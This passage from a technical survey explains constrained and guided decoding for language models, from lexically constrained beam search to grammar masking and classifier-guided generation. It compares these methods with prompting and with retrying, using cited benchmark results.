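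Placing the required words well matters in practice, although BLEU is an imperfect test of placement. Hokamp and Liu translated software texts using technical terms extracted automatically from earlier translations. For English–German, grid beam search raised BLEU from 26.2 to 28.0, while inserting the same terms at random positions lowered it to 25.2. For English–French, grid beam search raised the score from 32.5 to 35.1, but putting the terms at the front of the translation gave 34.5, even though the result would read badly. Most of the French gain could therefore have come from BLEU's credit for including the terms, wherever they appeared.

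In another test, a simulated user supplied up to three words at a time from the human reference translation. After three rounds, English–German BLEU rose from 18.4 to 43.9. The gain shows that the method can use corrections well, but the user was giving it parts of the right answer.

### Dividing a fixed beam

Grid beam search keeps one more beam than there are required tokens, so each added token makes it slower. Because many words consist of several tokens, the number of beams grows quickly. Constrained beam search, a related method by Anderson and colleagues, tracks which required words are present instead of how many. It needs a beam for every combination of those words, so four words require 16 beams.

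Post and Vilar (2018), in *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, keep one fixed-size beam and divide it among the rows, which they call banks. At each step their method collects three kinds of candidates: the k most probable extensions overall, every partial text extended with each required token it still lacks, and every partial text extended with its most probable next token. It then sorts the candidates into banks by the number of required tokens they contain.

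With a beam of ten and four required tokens, each of the five banks starts with two places. At the first step no candidate can contain more than one required token, so the method reassigns the upper banks' unused places to the other banks. It moves places to the upper banks later, as candidates reach them. The method allows the end marker only when a candidate contains every required token. If a candidate starts a required phrase but breaks off partway through, the method marks the whole phrase as missing again.

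Decoding with dynamic beam allocation took about 0.6 seconds per sentence regardless of the number of constraints, about three times as long as ordinary beam search. At the same running time, it scored 26.7 BLEU, compared with 25.6 for grid beam search. However, a fixed beam can be too small for the number of constraints. When Post and Vilar used a beam of five and required four random words from the reference, the translations scored worse than those produced without constraints, even though the decoder had been given part of the reference.

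The required words usually ended up in sensible places. Their relative positions in the output and in the reference had a correlation of 0.82. However, the method guarantees that a required word appears even when it doesn't fit the sentence's meaning. When Post and Vilar required the word "weak" in such a sentence, the decoder put it in a haphazard place.

### Alternatives, bans and looking ahead

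CommonGen accepts any inflected form of a word, which is awkward for a method that needs exact tokens. In *NEUROLOGIC DECODING*, Lu, West and colleagues (2020) let the user write constraints as clauses. A clause such as "food or foods" is satisfied if either form appears, and the output should satisfy every clause. Clauses can also ban words, so the constraints for a recipe might be "(onion or vegetables) and (steak or beef) and not pork".

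At each step, NeuroLogic discards candidates that have permanently violated a ban. Among the rest, it keeps those that rank high on both probability and the number of satisfied clauses. It then groups them by which clauses they have permanently satisfied, and fills the beam by taking the best candidate from each group in turn. In dynamic beam allocation, a text with "dog" and a text with "frisbee" would compete for places in the same bank, but NeuroLogic puts them in different groups. This keeps the beam from filling with texts that all used the easiest word first. A candidate also gets a small bonus for a partly completed phrase, such as "apple" when the phrase is "apple tree". NeuroLogic outputs the best text among those that satisfy the most clauses, so it doesn't guarantee that every clause is satisfied.

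The older methods raised coverage but lowered quality. On CommonGen, GPT-2 Large fine-tuned on the task's examples reached 82.2% coverage and a SPICE score of 27.1 with ordinary beam search. Grid beam search raised coverage to 97.2% but lowered SPICE to 25.1. NeuroLogic improved both, to 97.7% and 30.3. In recipe writing, it raised the share of ingredients mentioned from 86.5% to 95.8% and cut invented ingredients from 14.3% to 0.6% of the number given.

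NeuroLogic still scores a candidate mostly by what it already contains. *NEUROLOGIC A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) added an estimate of what comes next, an idea taken from A-star, a search algorithm for finding short paths. The decoder extends each candidate by a few tokens, usually greedily. It then finds the point in this continuation where a missing word would be most probable, and adds a multiple of the logarithm of that probability to the candidate's score. Suppose "snow" is still missing and the next word could be "summer" or "winter". The model may give "summer" a higher probability, but the decoder can choose "winter" because "snow" is much more likely to follow it. Looking five to seven tokens ahead worked best, and looking further made the results worse.

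Human raters, three for each sentence, judged the plausibility of the scenes on a three-point scale for 100 CommonGen word sets. The results are all from 2021 and for GPT-2.

| GPT-2 version | Decoding method | Coverage (%) | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned | Grid beam search | 97.4 | 2.17 |
| Fine-tuned | Dynamic beam allocation | 97.5 | 2.30 |
| Fine-tuned | NeuroLogic | 97.7 | 2.56 |
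| Fine-tuned | NeuroLogic with greedy look-ahead | 97.8 | 2.67 |
| Not fine-tuned | NeuroLogic | 96.7 | 2.52 |
| Not fine-tuned | NeuroLogic with greedy look-ahead | 97.1 | 2.70 |

The methods differ little in coverage but a lot in plausibility. The model without fine-tuning did about as well as the fine-tuned one, although with ordinary beam search it had covered only 8.3% of the words, because it ignored the word list and wrote about something else. Nearly all the coverage therefore came from the decoder. The plausibility ratings are more informative about GPT-2 itself, which could often write a plausible scene once a good search had supplied the words. The raters didn't judge ordinary beam search, so their scores can't show whether enforcing the words made sentences more or less plausible.

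### Words that pass the check and spoil the sentence

The sentences generated for *ball, dog, mouth, run* help explain these ratings. The fine-tuned GPT-2 wrote "A dog is run over by a ball and mouth agape" with grid beam search. With dynamic beam allocation, it wrote about a dog that is run over by a ball and then "bites his mouth". Both sentences contain all four words and get full marks for coverage. NeuroLogic with look-ahead produced "A dog running with a ball in its mouth."

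The bad sentences seem to have gone wrong early. "Run over" satisfies the constraint on *run* but leaves no natural place for *mouth*. The decoder cannot end the sentence without that word, so it eventually has to add it somewhere. Another grid beam search output, for *dog, scrub, soap, water*, was "Soap and water scrubbed dog with a towel", which again uses every word but has the soap and water doing the scrubbing.

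### Enforcing a word or asking for it

A user can also write the constraint into the prompt. *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints* (Mousavi and Termehchy, 2023) compared this with constrained decoding on CommonGen, using Llama-2 7B without fine-tuning. It tested NeuroLogic and sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps several weighted drafts and masks the vocabulary where a required word has to go. The prompt in the table includes two worked examples.

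| Method | Coverage (%) | Sentences with every word (%) | SPICE | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt only | 76.7 | 38.7 | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| NeuroLogic only | 2.4 | 0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo only | 100 | 100 | 15.4 | 22.9 |
| Prompt and NeuroLogic | 93.8 | 75.5 | 23.7 | 5.1 |
| Prompt and sequential Monte Carlo | 100 | 100 | 20.6 | 30.0 |

When the prompt asked for the required words but decoding didn't enforce them, most sentences left out at least one. Enforcing the words without asking for them produced bad sentences or sentences with none of the words. Combining the prompt with NeuroLogic gave the best quality, likely because the prompt makes the required words more probable, so the decoder has to force them less.

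NeuroLogic's 2.4% is hard to reconcile with the 96% or more it had reached on GPT-2. Mousavi and Termehchy point to the lack of fine-tuning, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 wasn't fine-tuned in the earlier result either. The pruning settings or other details of the setup may have mattered, so the 2.4% is weak evidence against NeuroLogic in general.

Stronger models need much less help. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, found that when simply asked to, GPT-4 used every required word in 95% of its CommonGen sentences, compared with 91% for GPT-3.5 and 63% for Llama 3 8B. But each CommonGen set has at most five words, and they belong together. When Li and colleagues drew the words at random, GPT-3.5 succeeded 98% of the time with three words and 13% with 15. Changing the temperature or the truncation rule moved coverage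 by no more than four percentage points, so better sampling settings wouldn't have fixed the drop.

A word's position in the list affected whether the models used it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more likely to use words near the start, while Llama 2 7B favoured those near the end. The models also struggled with compound words. In sets of five words, GPT-4 covered 92% of ordinary words but only 58% of compounds, because it split the rest into their parts. Asked for a sentence with *courthouse, build, attract*, one model wrote about a basketball player with a court beside his house. Li and colleagues suspect that tokenization is the cause, as the model may receive "courthouse" in pieces. A decoder that enforced the word as one fixed phrase would at least prevent the split.

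### Forbidden words in the game of Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a target word without using the forbidden words on a card, and others try to guess it. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, tested two small open models on 194 Italian cards. They counted a description as compliant if it avoided the target word, the forbidden words and any word sharing a root with a forbidden word. The table gives the percentage of compliant descriptions.

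| Model | No instruction | Prompted | Banned in advance | Checked word by word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0 | 91.2 | 98.5 | 96.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 24.7 | 72.2 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | 34.0 | 97.4 | 92.3 | 87.1 |

Banning a word takes more than setting one probability to zero, because a word can have many forms and a token can belong to many words. The advance ban blocks every token that shares a beginning with a forbidden word or its stem. One card forbids the exclamation "per la miseria", which includes the Italian words for "for" and "the", so the program blocked 2,171 tokens, among them common prepositions and pieces of unrelated words. The word-by-word method lets the model finish each word and then checks its stem. If the word is forbidden, the decoder returns to the start of the word and blocks its first token at that position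 only.

With reasoning switched on, gpt-oss-20b obeyed the rules more often when prompted to than when the decoder constrained its output. Both bans kept out nearly all forbidden words, but the model used the target word in 7.7% of descriptions under the advance ban and 12.4% under the word-by-word check, compared with 2.1% when prompted. Under either ban, nobody had told the model to avoid the target word, and the decoder didn't block it. With the obvious clues blocked, the target word may have become one of the more probable words left. Adding it to the ban would remove these failures, so they come more from an incomplete list of banned words than from constrained decoding itself.

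Following the rules didn't make the descriptions good. Human guessers found the target from 24 of 63 constrained descriptions (38%) and 15 of 64 prompted ones (23%). With samples this small, the difference is only suggestive, and some of it may come from descriptions that gave the answer away. When people wrote the descriptions, the guessers succeeded 85% to 95% of the time. In one constrained description, Gemma called semolina a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear, which breaks no rule but makes the word impossible to guess.

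### Where asking is enough

A newer study, *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), tested 15 stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus. Each prompt contained between one and 12 requirements from a pool of 36 types, some about words and others about such things as sentence counts or alphabetical order. Simple programs checked every answer.

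The models included the given words 98% of the time when that was the only requirement, and they did equally well when they only had to avoid one forbidden word. Averaged over all numbers of requirements, the rates fell to 80% for including words and 90% for avoiding one, which were still among the best results in the test. Across all types of requirement, models given eight met an average of 41% of them, and met all eight in only 5.7% of cases. Even GPT-5.5 met every requirement less than half the time when there were seven or more.

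Vasileva found that failures on different requirements were nearly independent, so a model that meets each of eight requirements 90% of the time would meet all of them in about 43% (0.9⁸) of its answers. Accepting the best of five attempts let models handle only one or two more requirements, because they tended to repeat the same failures. The limit on output length caused some of the failures. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

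For a few everyday words in a short text, asking a strong recent model to include them is usually enough, and a special decoder adds little. Enforcing the words with a decoder is still useful when the list is long, when the exact form matters, or when a single omission would be serious. For example, in the 2021 experiments by Lu and colleagues on translation with fixed terms, an ordinary English–German system used the required term 85.0% of the time. NeuroLogic with look-ahead raised this to 97.2% and slightly improved BLEU, from 32.9 to 33.7. The translation system couldn't take instructions, so the result doesn't show how much a decoder would add to a current model that can.

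Language models also still struggle to follow some simple bans when given them as instructions. The models in Vasileva's study avoided a given letter only 47% of the time when that was their sole requirement. Some failures were refusals that used the letter while explaining the problem. A decoder could guarantee that the letter never appears by masking every token that contains it, although the wording might suffer.

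Enforcement requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't offer. Li and colleagues tested a method that doesn't need them. A program finds the words missing from the model's first answer, asks the model for a second text containing those words, and has it merge the two. For recipes with 15 ingredients, this raised the share of Llama 2 7B's answers that mentioned every ingredient from 5% to 98%, while GPT-4 without the extra steps reached 45%. The score measures only whether the ingredients appear, not the quality of the merged recipes.

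## Structural constraints and how masking changes the model's distribution

A program that reads a model's output usually needs it to follow a format, not just contain certain words. A weather service may accept only a JSON object with a city and a date, so one missing bracket makes the request fail. A structural constraint requires the whole output to belong to a formal language, which is a set of strings defined by exact rules. The set may contain just two strings, such as "yes" and "no", or infinitely many, such as all valid Python programs.

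The decoder enforces the constraint by masking, as it would for a banned word, but the list of valid tokens now changes at every step. A token is valid if at least one continuation after it ends in a string that belongs to the language. An unfinished object such as {"city": is therefore fine, although it isn't JSON yet. The end marker is valid only when the text is already complete. If A is the set of valid tokens after the text so far, masking draws the next token v from

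q(v | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) = p(v | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) / Σ_{u in A} p(u | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

for v in A, and gives every other token probability zero. Software usually does this by setting the logits of invalid tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. The arithmetic is trivial, but finding A is not. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 one of about 262,000, and a naive program would test every one of them at every step.

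### From a pattern to a list of tokens

A regular expression describes a pattern of characters. Software can turn any regular expression into a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one character at a time and updates its state after each one. The current state holds everything about the text so far that affects what may come next.

Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, give the example of a pattern for decimal numbers that allows any number of digits, an optional decimal point, then any number of digits. The vocabulary has five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". Before a decimal point has appeared, every token except "A" is valid. After ".2", only "42" and "1" are valid, because a number can't have two decimal points.

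The list of valid tokens depends only on the automaton's state, so a program can compute all the lists before generation starts. It runs each token through the automaton from each state and records which tokens are valid there. During generation, the program finds the mask with a single look-up, whatever the size of the vocabulary. Willard and Louf built this method into the open-source library Outlines.

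Grammar constraints are harder to enforce because a language model's tokens rarely match the units of a formal language. A programming language divides the call `foo(x="bar")` into a name, a bracket, another name, an equals sign, a quoted string and a closing bracket. A language model might have a single token for `x="` (a name, an operator and the start of a string) but split `bar` into `ba` and `r`. Restricting the model to tokens that line up with the grammar would be simple, but it can lower the quality of the output.

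Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, solve this by treating the vocabulary as an automaton that reads tokens and outputs their characters. Composition, a standard operation, then combines this automaton with the one for the constraint. The resulting automaton reads tokens directly and accepts every way of splitting a valid string into tokens. Using existing, highly optimised software for composition made the system much faster. It prepared a JSON constraint in a few milliseconds, while Outlines took tens of seconds.

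### Brackets inside brackets

A finite automaton can't check that brackets match at every depth, since it would need a separate state for each depth. JSON allows arrays inside arrays without limit, and most programming languages have similar nesting. Describing this nesting takes a context-free grammar, which is a list of rules that can refer to themselves or to each other. One rule might define an array as an opening bracket, some values and a closing bracket, while another allows a value to be an array.

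A parser for such a grammar keeps a stack of the structures that are still open. After `{"a": [1`, the stack holds an object with an array on top of it. The token `]` is valid and `}` is not. The two-character token `]}` is also valid, because it closes the array and then the object, but `]]` is not. To check these longer tokens, the parser has to look below the top of the stack.

Many practical constraints are simpler than this. A JSON schema lists the fields an object may have and their types. Koo and colleagues point out that general JSON needs a context-free grammar, but a schema that limits nesting can be converted into a regular expression.

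For full grammars, storing one mask per stack is impossible because there are infinitely many stacks. XGrammar, a widely used engine, sorts the vocabulary into three groups for each position in the grammar: tokens that are always valid, tokens that are never valid, and tokens such as "]}" whose validity depends on the rest of the stack. It only has to check the last group during generation. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, removed that check. They proved that the stacks on which a given token is valid form a regular language, so a finite automaton can read the stack once and return the mask for the whole vocabulary. Compared with earlier tools, their method computed masks up to 700 times faster for programming languages and up to 30 times faster for JSON schemas. It needs a preparation step, which can take a long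 time for a complex grammar.

Speed also depends on how the grammar is written. In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) proved that two grammars for the same language always give the same masks but can require very different amounts of computation. One example is the language of all strings made of the letters a and b. If the rule is "a string is a letter followed by a string", the parser does a constant amount of work per letter. If the rule is "a string is two strings joined together", a parser that tracks every possible analysis does work that grows with the square of the length, because it records every place where the string could be divided.

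When a model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks by calling other programs, the grammar keeps changing. Each request may offer a different set of tools, and the format of a call depends on which tool the model has just named. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) drew 100 tools at random from a pool of 1,908 for each of 100 requests. No complete grammar occurred twice, but about 80% of the smaller structures inside the grammars did. Their engine stores masks for these structures and computes a new mask only when generation reaches the structure that needs it. It lets the model write freely until a tag names a tool, then applies that tool's schema. In a test on function calls, it prepared a constraint in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the original XGrammar.

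### The conditional distribution

A perfect mask guarantees that any finished output is valid. It doesn't guarantee that valid outputs appear as often as the model's own probabilities imply. The natural standard is the conditional distribution, which restricts the model's distribution over whole outputs to the valid ones and rescales it. If L is the set of valid outputs,

p(y | x, valid) = p(y | x) / Σ_{y′ in L} p(y′ | x)

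for y in L, and zero otherwise. If one valid output is twice as probable as another under the model, it stays twice as probable here.

Sampling complete outputs and discarding the invalid ones draws from exactly this distribution. The method, called rejection sampling, works well if half the model's outputs are valid and badly if one in a million is. A decoder that works token by token can also be exact, but it has to look further ahead than masking does. Let c(v) be the chance that the model, left to itself after adding token v, would go on to finish a valid output. The exact rule is

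q*(v | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) ∝ p(v | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) × c(v)

where the sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled to add up to one. As Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, masking amounts to replacing c(v) with 1 whenever it is above zero. A token that leads to a valid output once in a million tries gets the same treatment as one that always does.

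A small example in *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026), adapted from Park and colleagues, shows how much masking can change a model's distribution. A model writes strings of five binary digits, and each digit is 0 or 1 with probability one half, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The grammar accepts only 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. Since these 17 valid strings are equally probable under the model, each should get 1/17 of the probability when the output is restricted to valid strings.

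Masking gives a different result. At the first step both digits are valid, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. If the decoder draws 0, the only valid string left is 00000, so the mask forces the remaining four digits and 00000 has probability 1/2. If the decoder draws 1, every continuation is valid and the mask changes nothing, so each of the sixteen strings that start with 1 has probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32.

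| Strings | Model | Conditional distribution | Masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Each of the 16 that begin with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
| Each of the 15 others | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

The fifteen invalid strings had a total probability of 15/32. The conditional distribution spreads this evenly among the valid strings, but masking gives all of it to 00000, because that is the only valid string that also starts with 0.

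The exact rule avoids this at the first step. After a 0, the model writes four more zeros with probability 1/16, so c(0) = 1/16. After a 1, every ending is valid, so c(1) = 1. The weights are 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 for 0 and 1/2 × 1 = 16/32 for 1, which rescale to 1/17 and 16/17. The later digits then divide the 16/17 equally among sixteen strings, so each gets 1/17.

Park and colleagues found a similar effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, and without a constraint it produced one about 90% of the time. When masking restricted it to the example's grammar, the rate fell to 30%. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit, and the grammar forces every output that starts with 0 to be 00000, which ends in the wrong digit.

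That accounts for about half of the outputs, so some of those that began with 1 must also have ended in 0. This probably happened because the prompt didn't mention the five-digit limit. The model may have written a 0 in fifth place as part of a longer string that would have ended in 1, but the mask ended the string there. The exact rule would have made that 0 unlikely, because the model would seldom have stopped there without the mask.

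The same thing can happen when a model fills in an ordinary form. Suppose a field for wind direction accepts only "north", "south" or "unknown", and the report the model is reading doesn't give a direction. The model starts its answer with "no" 70% of the time, "unknown" 25% of the time and "so" 5% of the time. Without the mask, it nearly always continues "no" to "none given", and to "north" only 1% of the time. The mask allows "no" because "north" begins with it, and then forces the rest of the word, so the output is "north" in 70% of cases. If the model completes the other two answers reliably, the exact rule gives "north" about 2%, "south" 16% and "unknown" 81%.

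Masking doesn't distort the model's distribution when c(v) is the same for every valid token, because rescaling cancels a common factor. Alpay and Senturk derived limits on the distortion at a single step in terms of how widely c(v) varies. A prompt that describes the format well should therefore reduce the distortion. If the model would almost always produce a valid output without masking, c(v) is close to 1 for all the tokens it is likely to choose. In the weather example, listing the three permitted answers in the prompt would probably have been enough.

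Computing c(v) exactly is infeasible for real outputs because it requires adding up the model's probabilities over all valid continuations. With only ten valid choices at each of 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ continuations. Guided decoding uses an estimate of c(v) instead.

A mask also can't make the output end. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) describes decoders that kept opening new objects or arrays inside the old ones. Each step was valid, but the text never reached a point where it could stop. Raising the length limit from 512 tokens to as many as 4,096 barely increased the share of outputs that satisfied the schema, and made some tools much slower.

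### How much of JSON Schema the tools handle

JSON Schema, the standard language for describing JSON formats, has dozens of features, and a tool can enforce only those its developers have translated into masks. To measure the gaps, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from public code and the settings of real software. They ran each open-source tool with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and allowed 40 seconds to prepare each schema and another 40 to generate the output. The table gives the percentage of schemas for which the output was valid. OpenAI's service used the company's own model, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

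| Schemas | No constraint | Guidance | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Outlines | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function calls | 90 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 95 | 89 |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65 | 86 | 75 | 79 | 59 | 29 |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38 | 69 | 57 | 52 | 29 | 12 |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13 | 41 | 39 | 28 | 3 | 9 |

All the tools did well on function calls, which have simple schemas. On the largest schemas in the table, even the best tool produced valid output less than half the time. Outlines did worse than unconstrained generation on the three GitHub sets, mainly because it ran out of time. OpenAI scored low because its service rejected most of the schemas, but when it accepted one, its output was valid in at least 92% of cases on every set in the table.

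When a tool refuses a schema, the user at least knows that something is wrong. Geng and colleagues also ran the open-source tools on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features, and found failures that give no such warning. XGrammar refused schemas in only three categories but would have let some invalid output through in 38. Guidance refused schemas in 25 categories and let invalid output through in one. Some tools also blocked valid output. This may be the worst failure for a user, because the result passes every check even though the mask has ruled out the answer the model would have given.

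These results date from early 2025, and the tools have since improved. By May of that year, according to Guidance's developers, OpenAI had switched to the engine behind Guidance, which let it handle a wider range of schemas. But in *STAGE* (2026), a study of turning documents into JSON, XGrammar still could not express 6.2% of 851 test schemas.

### Speed, and the alternative of trying again

Constrained decoding can be slower or faster than plain decoding. Geng and colleagues timed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which took 15 to 17 milliseconds per token without a constraint. With Outlines it took 30 to 47 milliseconds per token, after three to eight seconds of preparation for most sets of schemas. With Guidance it took 6 to 10 milliseconds per token. Where the schema allows just one continuation, such as the name of a required field, Guidance writes it straight into the output, so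 the model doesn't have to choose each token.

Computing the mask now takes very little time. Guidance's developers report an average of about 50 microseconds, which would be about 0.3% of the time the Llama model needed for a token. The slowdown for a whole system is somewhat larger. *XGrammar-2* reports a slowdown of at most 6% on function calls, while in *STAGE* the original XGrammar added about 9% to the time for a single request and cut a busy server's token throughput by 15%. The relative slowdown is largest for small models, because computing a mask takes as long for them as for large models with the same vocabulary.

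A program can also let the model write freely, check the result and ask again if it is invalid. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, in *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, compared this with the built-in structured output of two commercial models on the same 9,558 schemas. They allowed up to five retries, either starting afresh each time or giving the model the error messages from the failed check.

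| Model | Method | Valid at first attempt (%) | Valid in the end (%) | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano | Structured output | 50.2 | 50.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | Fresh retries | 86 | 94 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | Retries with error messages | 86 | 94 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Structured output | 77.9 | 77.9 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fresh retries | 91 | 97 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Retries with error messages | 91 | 98 | 3.1 |

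The study's main result is that feeding back validation errors reaches about 95% coverage of the schemas, typically adding one to three seconds per schema. But most of the advantage over structured output was present before any feedback. A single unconstrained attempt by GPT-5 nano was valid for 86% of schemas, compared with 50.2% for structured output. The error messages themselves added less than one percentage point on most sets of schemas. They helped most on schemas with more than 500 fields, where they raised GPT-5 nano's rate from 86.6% to 92.1%, compared with 9.5% for structured output.

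Fresh retries also avoid the distortion that masking causes. They are a form of rejection sampling, so for any given schema, the outputs that pass the check follow the model's conditional distribution. When a model's output is valid nine times out of ten, this takes little more than one attempt on average.

Lee and colleagues attribute some of the failures of constrained decoding to features that no context-free grammar can express, such as rules that make one field depend on another. They include limits on length and on the size of numbers, which is too pessimistic because an automaton can count up to a fixed limit. A maximum of 10,000 characters takes roughly 10,000 states, but these states are nearly identical and can be merged. When the *XGrammar-2* engine did this, its average preparation time on the schemas from *JSONSchemaBench* fell from 535 milliseconds to 5.

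The case for retrying is strongest for formats the model knows well, such as JSON, which is very common in training data. Lee and colleagues accept that masking may be better for unfamiliar formats and when there is no time for a second attempt. Their benchmark also counts every schema equally, whereas much everyday use may involve simple function calls. On those, GPT-5 nano's structured output was valid 97.0% of the time, and retrying with error messages raised this only to 98.8%.

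## Guided decoding by an estimate of where the text is heading

In this section, "guided decoding" means multiplying each next token's probability by an estimate of how good the finished text will be if the decoder picks that token. The estimate comes from a guide, which may be a classifier, a simpler language model or an ordinary program. Some software uses the same phrase for masking, and Willard and Louf called their masking method "guided generation".

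The user first chooses a score φ(y), zero or higher, for finished texts. The goal is to draw outputs from the model's distribution, reweighted by that score:

g(y | x) = p(y | x) × φ(y) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To do this one token at a time, the decoder needs V, the average score of all the texts the model might go on to write, weighted by their probabilities. The exact rule is

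g(v | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) ∝ p(v | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) × V(y₁, …, y_{t−1}, v)

Suppose a translation should be formal, and the model continues "Do you" with "want" 80% of the time and "prefer" 20%. If 10% of the model's sentences are formal after "want" and 60% are after "prefer", multiplying each word's probability by its chance of leading to a formal sentence gives 0.08 and 0.12. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives "want" a probability of 40% and "prefer" 60%.

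If φ is 1 for valid texts and 0 for all others, V is the chance of a valid ending, c(v), and g is the conditional distribution. A reward model, a network trained to predict how highly people would rate a text, gives a graded score instead. Because its reward r(y) can be negative, a common choice is φ(y) = exp(r(y)/β), which is always positive. A smaller β gives the reward more influence.

Like c(v), V is usually infeasible to compute exactly, and the methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

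### Classifiers that read unfinished text

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, train a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have a wanted property. They start with finished texts that have labels, such as formal or informal, and turn every beginning of each text into a training example with the same label. If a is the property, Bayes' rule then gives

P(v | text so far, a) ∝ P(v | text so far) × P(a | text so far, v)

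The language model supplies the first factor and the classifier the second. To save time, FUDGE considers only the 200 most probable next tokens.

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on rhyming couplets. They gave GPT-2 Medium the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, and it had to write a second line that followed the metre, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. A separate classifier handled each requirement, and the decoder multiplied their estimates. GPT-2 alone never met all three requirements, a version fine-tuned for the task did so 21% of the time, and FUDGE did so 44% of the time. In one example, the second line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. Writing "clear" after seven syllables would have placed the rhyme too early, but the decoder wrote "pretty" first and ended the line with "That's pretty clear."

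The text became less natural by automatic measures. Its perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable to another language model, rose from 44 to 71, and its grammar score fell from 0.52 to 0.44. Shakespeare's own lines scored worse on both measures, so the measures are at best a rough guide to quality.

A classifier trained on people's writing estimates how those writers would continue a text, rather than how the model would. *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) avoids this mismatch by training its guide, NADO, on the model's own samples. The couplet classifiers were also trained on GPT-2's own text. For NADO, the user supplies a checker that labels a finished text "yes" or "no". The model writes many texts, the checker labels them, and a small network learns to predict R, the probability that the finished text will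 get a "yes", at every point in a text. The decoder then multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of R after the token to R before it.

When multiplied over a whole text, these ratios cancel, leaving only R at the end divided by R at the start, so errors in the middle need not build up. This works if the average of R over the possible next tokens equals the current R, as it does for the true probabilities. Meng and colleagues therefore penalise the network during training when its estimates don't meet this condition.

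They also proved limits on the resulting error, measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If R is always within a factor δ of the true value, the divergence is below (2L + 2) ln δ for a text of L tokens, and below 2 ln δ if the rule holds exactly. With 20 tokens and δ = 1.1, the limits are 4.0 and 0.19.

Running the guide at most doubles the time per token. The guide is hard to train when the model almost never satisfies the checker, because nearly every label is then "no". Meng and colleagues suggest sampling with a partly trained guide to find more successes, and correcting for the change in sampling in the training objective.

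### A guide for common sense

*BOOST* (Tian, Zhang and Peng, 2023) replaced NADO's yes-or-no checker with a score for common sense. The scorer breaks a sentence into simple claims, such as "a horse is capable of riding bikes". COMET, a network trained on a database of everyday knowledge, then lists 128 things a horse might be capable of. The claim's score is its similarity to the closest item on the list, and the sentence's score is the average over its claims.

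The guide was trained on a single graphics processor, using 1.5 million sentences generated by GPT-2 Large or 300,000 generated by Alpaca 7B. The table shows results on CommonGen, with human ratings of common sense on a scale from 1 to 4. The two models were rated separately, so ratings are comparable only within the same model.

| Guide | GPT-2 coverage (%) | GPT-2 rating | Alpaca coverage (%) | Alpaca rating |
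| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.7 | 2.31 | 90.4 | 2.98 |
| NADO with a word check | 96.1 | 2.38 | 95.3 | 3.03 |
| BOOST, common sense only | 90.9 | 2.64 | 92.1 | 3.36 |
| BOOST with a word check | 96.1 | 2.54 | 95.0 | 3.32 |

Each guide mainly improved what its checker measured. The word check raised coverage by about five points but barely changed the ratings, while the common-sense score mainly raised the ratings. Given the words *ant, eat, telephone*, a model guided only by the word check wrote that the ant was eating the phone like a snack, while BOOST produced "A black ant eating on the side of a brown telephone."

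The gains are notable because the scorer covers only four kinds of relation, such as what a thing is used for or where it is found, and correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.28). BLEU would have been a worse measure of common sense, since across these systems it closely followed coverage and had almost no correlation with the human ratings. In a separate round of ratings on CommonGen, BOOST raised the rating of Alpaca, prompted with worked examples, from 3.32 to 3.44, compared with 3.46 for ChatGPT and 3.49 for the human sentences.

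### A simpler model with a computable future

Another approach is to look ahead with a model simple enough to allow an exact calculation, instead of with the language model itself. One such model is the hidden Markov model, which has a fixed set of hidden states. At each step it moves to a state with a probability that depends only on the previous state, then emits a token with a probability that depends only on the new state.

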